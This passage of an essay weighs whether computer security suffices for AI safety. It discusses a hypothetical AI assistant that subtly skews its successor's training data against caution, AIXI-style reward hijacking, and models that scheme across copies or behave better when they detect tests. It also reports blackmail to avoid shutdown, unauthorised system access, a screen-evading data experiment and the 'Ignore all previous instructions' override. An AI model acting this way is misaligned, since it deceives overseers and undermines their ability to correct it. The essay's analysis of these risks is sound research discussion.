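|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, with elite exploits available | 41% | 15% |
| Increase over no further AI progress | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage, with elite exploits available | $67 billion | $33 billion |

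On either measure, the risk rises roughly three- to fivefold. These increases are more believable than the dollar figures. Worms that caused at least $1 billion in damage cost about $1 billion a year on average between 2009 and 2025, so Halstead and Righetti consider the estimates of $10–15 billion without further AI progress implausibly high. The probabilities look more reasonable. Dividing them by the forecast increases gives a yearly chance without further AI progress of about 12% for the experts and 5% for the superforecasters. The historical rate is about 6% a year, based on one worm of that size, NotPetya, in those 17 years.

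The survey is directly relevant to the defender argument because, in its scenario, defenders could download the same model as easily as attackers. The respondents still expected the danger to at least triple, and some described a dangerous period just after a new capability appears. But the respondents were forecasting a single year, so their answers don't conflict with the view that defenders would have the advantage later.

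Halstead and Righetti also asked about giving defenders a head start, in which Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of security researchers would get the unrestricted model four months before everyone else. The median respondent in both groups expected this to reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several thought four months might be too short. The report estimates that it may now take two weeks to three months for 90% of a popular program's users to install a patch. If it took three months, the companies would have only a month to find the flaws and write the patches. Others objected that releasing the model afterwards would cancel much of the benefit.

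The respondents did not expect AI to reach this level soon. The report's summary gives median forecasts of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, while a later chapter puts each a year later. These forecasts all predate Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now call them conservative. They don't think AI has met their definition yet, because Anthropic has not released Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that an equally capable model that anyone could freely download would meet it.

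Anthropic in effect gave defenders a head start by first offering Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations that defend software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient. They expect freely available models to match the best closed ones within months, and they worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which have few people to secure their software. They propose that governments fund AI-assisted testing and repairs for these places as well as for technology companies, though they note that the US federal government is not known for competence at this kind of task.

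## What would perfect security still leave unsolved?

With perfect security, every program would do exactly what its specification says, every account would have only the access its task needs, and nobody would ever steal a password. An AI couldn't break into anything, but critics of the sufficiency claim think it could still do great harm, and they give four main reasons. First, nobody can write down in full what an AI should pursue. Second, nobody understands a model well enough to check what it does pursue. Third, copies of a model share its faults, so they make poor checks on one another. Fourth, a sufficiently capable system might leave people no chance to correct a mistake.

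### The research assistant

In one hypothetical case, an AI company has an AI research assistant prepare training data for its next model. For each of 100,000 requests, the assistant chooses which of two acceptable answers the next model should learn from. One answer in each pair proceeds with the task, and the other checks with a person first. An impartial judge would choose the cautious answer half the time, but the assistant chooses it 45% of the time. As a result, the next model is slightly more likely to press on with its tasks and slightly less likely to let anyone interrupt.

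The assistant read only files it had permission to read and wrote only to the dataset. It didn't copy any weights or use the internet, and the log of its actions is complete. A flawless permission system would have allowed every step, because choosing answers was the assistant's job.

The accounting firm's bookkeeper, who put a fake employee on the payroll, also stayed within the rules. But anyone can compare a payroll with the people who work in the office, while the AI company has no record of correct choices to compare with the assistant's.

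A good security review would still catch a lot. The reviewers would ask why a model was choosing its successor's training data by itself. They would want a record of who made each choice, and a copy of the original pairs so that the company could redo the work. They might also judge a sample of the pairs again. In 200 pairs, they would expect about 100 cautious answers and find about 90. Chance alone would produce a shortfall at least that large about one time in eleven. In 10,000 pairs, the shortfall would be about 500, which is far too large to be chance. But the reviewers would have to think of counting cautious answers and know that half was the right share.

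AI systems already do work like the assistant's. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

Training data can also do harm without looking harmful. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned but would pass a screen similar to those Anthropic uses in production. They let Claude practise against the screen, which is only one of several defences, and it succeeded after enough attempts. The experiment shows that such data can exist, but not that an assistant would write it unasked.

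### A policy nobody can write

A security policy defines who may do what, and security engineers enforce it. The bank that refused payroll runs above $55,000 could state its policy in one sentence. Nobody has a comparable statement of what an AI should pursue, and short attempts tend to go wrong when a capable system follows them literally.

The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a general intelligence that takes whatever actions bring it the most reward. Hutter imagined that its makers would control the reward signal and use it to train AIXI to behave as they wished. According to Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. AIXI would then be working as designed, because the design specifies only that it maximize reward.

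The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, compares misaligned AI to companies. Society wants companies to provide useful things without doing harm, but that is hard to enforce, so in practice society tells them to maximise profit within the law. Some then legally lobby for laws that suit them. Bengio argues that more powerful companies find more loopholes, and that a large gap in power between AI and people could likewise magnify a slight misalignment.

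But developers don't need a complete written policy if a model can learn one from examples, as children mostly do. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues that a model picks up a tendency roughly in proportion to how much of its training data demonstrates it. Human writing contains many examples of people acting on human values. The results so far are encouraging. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (2025) judges that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", and says he would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a median human.

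Hubinger is still very worried about future models. When a model learns from examples, developers don't have to write the policy themselves, but they then have to find out which policy the model learned. The research assistant's successor also learned from examples, and those examples were slightly wrong.

### One part that nobody understands

The CrowdStrike crash came from a mismatch between an update and the software that read it, both of which programmers could have fully understood. In *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?*, Buck Shlegeris argues that computer security is mostly about such failures, in which understandable parts interact in ways nobody expected.

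His example is SQL injection. A website builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types part of a command can therefore get the database to run it, even though the joining and the database both work as designed.

Shlegeris writes that AI deployments have "vastly fewer moving parts that you have vastly less understanding of". A reader objected that each of a model's parameters should count as a part. Shlegeris replied that considering the parameters separately doesn't help much in practice, so people end up reasoning about the model as a whole. In the research-assistant example, a reviewer could know everything about the file system, the permissions and the log and still not know why the assistant preferred one answer to the other.

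Engineers do contain things they don't understand, and the access argument doesn't require knowing an AI's goals. Shlegeris agrees with much of this. He expects that a catastrophic failure would probably involve a model exploiting security vulnerabilities, which is close to the route claim, and he considers much of the work of restricting a model to be ordinary security engineering. But a container only limits what a model can reach, and the company itself took the assistant's choices outside the container because it wanted to use them.

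Researchers might also learn to look inside the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes how Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of particular misbehaviour. The team made this change partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading a model's written reasoning is the easiest way to find out what it is doing, but this is becoming less reliable as models improve.

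### Asking a copy

Shlegeris finds that the field dealing with dishonest employees comes closest to the AI problem of those he compares. An AI, like an employee, has the access somebody decided to give it.

Companies often protect themselves by having one employee check another's work. Suppose that 1% of a company's programmers are dishonest and that a randomly chosen colleague reviews every change. The author and the reviewer will both be dishonest for about one change in 10,000. Now suppose that copies of a single AI model do both jobs, with a 1% chance that the model is dishonest. If it is, every copy is. The chance that author and reviewer are both dishonest is therefore 1%, and adding ten more copies as reviewers would not reduce it. Shlegeris considers it very unlikely that 90% of a large technology company's staff are spies, but quite plausible that an AI schemes consistently across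 all its copies.

If a second copy of the research assistant checked the 100,000 choices, it would probably choose the same answers and approve the work, without any collusion or deception.

Faults shared by every copy of an AI also help defenders. A test that exposes a fault in one copy exposes it in all of them, and the developer can retrain every copy at once, which no employer can do with its staff. A developer can also monitor everything its AI does, whereas employees can talk to one another outside work. But OpenAI's July incident shows that developers may not use this ability.

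The company could have a different model do the checking, which would help if the two models had different faults. Pope points out that powerful AIs are trained mostly on human text, much of it from a single collection of web pages called Common Crawl. He takes this as a reason to expect AIs to resemble people, but it is also a reason to expect them to resemble one another. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud or mislabelled data in test scenarios.

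Safety methods may also share weaknesses. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, argues that methods for preventing malicious behaviour will stop working once people can't recognise such behaviour even when an adviser they don't fully trust points it out. Different methods may all fail at about the same time, possibly before AI is broadly superhuman.

### Is training a contest?

In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box contained a card to mail to the company with an address where it would send the ants. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He writes that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail.

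Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this idea to AI in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He calls imagining attacks and blocking them "ordinary paranoia". The harder skill is designing a system that stays safe even if some of its designer's assumptions are wrong.

Passwords show the difference. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the file of passwords, then encrypts it and hides the key. If the programmer hides seven keys in seven places, the last five add little, much like the extra AI copies reviewing each other's work, because anyone who has found the first two has probably found a way to read the whole disk. A better design stores only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can check a typed password against but can't unscramble. An attacker who reads the file still has nothing the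 computer would accept as a password.

Yudkowsky once suggested measuring how fast an AI was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight. The person he was talking to thought such rapid improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that a safe design shouldn't depend on that guess. He said the AI should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it.

Yudkowsky thinks the security mindset is relevant wherever there is "optimization", by which he means any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes, even if there is no attacker. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but somebody searching for them might. Training is also a search for whatever scores well, and it may find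 ways of scoring well that the developer never imagined. In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky adds that designers of a very new kind of system have no established best practices to look up.

Pope objects that training usually has no opponent. Attackers adapt to a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks, so it will soon block almost none. Without an opponent, a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time keeps that success rate, and Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution. He also thinks machine learning is too strange for intuitions from other fields to be trustworthy, and remarks that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children.

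His 99% is less comforting in a takeoff, when each model helps train the next. If every generation has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that 12 in a row all go right is only about 89%.

Pope accepts that a catastrophic failure would create an opponent, the misaligned AI, but says an AI that might exist in the future can't interfere with alignment research today. However, an AI research assistant already exists when it chooses its successor's training data. Pope's objection is therefore strong for the first model in a chain but weak for any model that a misaligned predecessor helps to train.

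A commenter on Arbital's page makes a narrower objection. The commenter thinks it's sensible to assume, as a security engineer would, that a system may be extremely good at pursuing the goal its developers gave it, but much more speculative to assume that ordinary training may produce a hostile superintelligence with some other goal. Arbital's reply is that training usually produces something a little different from what its designers asked for, and that an advanced system might hide the difference.

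The two sides agree on the goal. Pope wants methods that don't create hostile intelligences in the first place. Arbital says the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone. It also says that security able to stop a superintelligence is unobtainable. The security mindset, as Yudkowsky and Arbital use it, is therefore an argument against the sufficiency claim.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares rely on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. Their complaint fairly describes the dialogue about passwords, but other researchers have compared the two fields in more detail.

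### Six parallels

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) examines safety fine-tuning, the stage when developers train an already capable model to refuse harmful requests. It draws six parallels with computer security, some much closer than others.

| Computer security | AI counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers get a program to treat data as code | Attackers get a model to treat data as instructions | Close |
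| Attackers search for unknown flaws | Users search for jailbreaks, prompts that get round safety training | Close |
| Engineers add security to the internet after building it | Developers add safety training to a model after its main training | Fairly close |
| Network operators announce false routes to attract traffic | Models find ways to score well without doing what people wanted | Loose |
| Malware behaves well on a test machine | Models behave well in a test they recognise | Close |
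| Engineers prove that critical software is correct | Developers prove that an AI's actions are safe | Weak so far |

The first parallel explains why prompt injection persists. Errors in handling memory, like the flaw in the accounting firm's file-sharing program, account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year. Programmers can avoid most of these errors by using a safer language, such as Rust. No one has an equivalent for language models, which receive instructions and data as one stream of text. For 22 months, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models.

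The parallel with routing is looser because a false route contradicts a fact that can be checked. Networks can use cryptography to verify who controls an address, but a signature can't show that an answer is what somebody wanted.

Malware often checks for signs of a test machine, such as an unusually small hard drive, and does nothing harmful if it finds them. Neel Nanda describes a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The model scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's tests, but it had detected when it was being tested and behaved much better at those times.

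Williams-King and colleagues recommend mathematical guarantees for systems whose failure would be catastrophic, and they point to the standards of NASA's programmers. At the 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines typical of professional software, a 400,000-line program would have 6,000 to 20,000 bugs. NASA spent about $30 million a year on a program of that size and reduced the number to about four. An AI might supply a proof that its proposed action is harmless, and a simple program could check that proof. But the researchers concede that the theorem would have to cover things like human intentions, which are hard to formalise, so the proof would depend on a policy that nobody can write.

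The close parallels mostly concern outsiders attacking a model, and security engineers can teach AI developers a lot about such attacks. The parallels that concern the model's own aims are weaker, except for the one about tests.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

Pope's confidence in training depends on whether a model that behaves well in training also behaves well elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this after finding that older Claude models faced with fictional dilemmas sometimes did drastic things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

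| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training directly on similar dilemmas appeared to succeed by this measure, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits covering other situations. A company that tested only with such dilemmas would have thought the problem was solved when the training had mostly hidden it.

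The advice data worked better, although it was much less like the test. In those conversations, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The model trained on this data also did best overall in an older version of the audits. Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that using both works best. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and act, and on stories about admirable AIs. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later training.

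OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from a similar method, in which a model was trained on documents about aligned or misaligned AI partway through its development. The documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. In more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, the kind of document made little difference. OpenAI calls these results early and hopes that other versions of the method will do better.

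This is bad news for anyone hoping to instil good values early, but mildly reassuring about the research assistant, since later training might wash out a slight slant in the data. Relying on that would be risky, though. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on the earlier training text about how they should behave. A reviewer who inspected only the fine-tuning data would find no difference between them.

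AI researchers may help here too. The best methods in Chen and colleagues' experiment carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained against, to audits over long conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the experiment covered only failures that people already knew how to measure, such as deception and flattery. The research assistant's slant would not be among them until somebody thought to look for it.

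Lindsey judged in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Results from Kutasov and colleagues suggest that how well the training generalises depends a good deal on the method. None of these experiments shows that a model's good behaviour would carry over to a system much more capable than the ones tested.

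### No second attempt

Security teams expect to find some flaws after release and correct them, as CrowdStrike did with its faulty update. A sufficiently capable AI with the wrong aims might prevent people from correcting it, so its developers might have to get it right the first time. Arbital compares this to building a space probe, where engineers can't wait for a crash to show them what to fix. According to Arbital, a security professional should urge people not to let the fate of the world depend on an operating system staying unhackable for a century.

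The best answer is that developers can practise on weaker systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, describes changes the company had already made. If AI improves smoothly, as Pope expects, developers will usually find each new fault in a model too weak to do lasting damage, and can fix it before building a stronger one.

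Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on an operational security failure and partly on two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Better security would have kept the models off those systems, but it would not have removed either tendency.

Practice also helps only if the faults of weak systems resemble those of strong ones and there is time to learn from them. Anthropic was still working on a full analysis of the incidents when it published its changes. In a takeoff, its newest models might by then have been well ahead of the ones it was investigating.

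Perfect security would remove many of the ways an AI could make itself impossible to correct. The AI couldn't steal passwords or copy itself to other people's machines. It could still persuade people, whose brains, as Arbital notes, have no security guarantees. And it wouldn't need to persuade anyone to give it power if companies were already handing decisions to their models as part of normal business.

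Suppose the research assistant's slant survives training, and each model chooses the cautious answer a tenth less often than the model before it. The share of cautious answers falls from 50% to 45% in the first generation and to about 14% by the twelfth. The company could still retrain on the original pairs if somebody noticed and people still decided which models to train.
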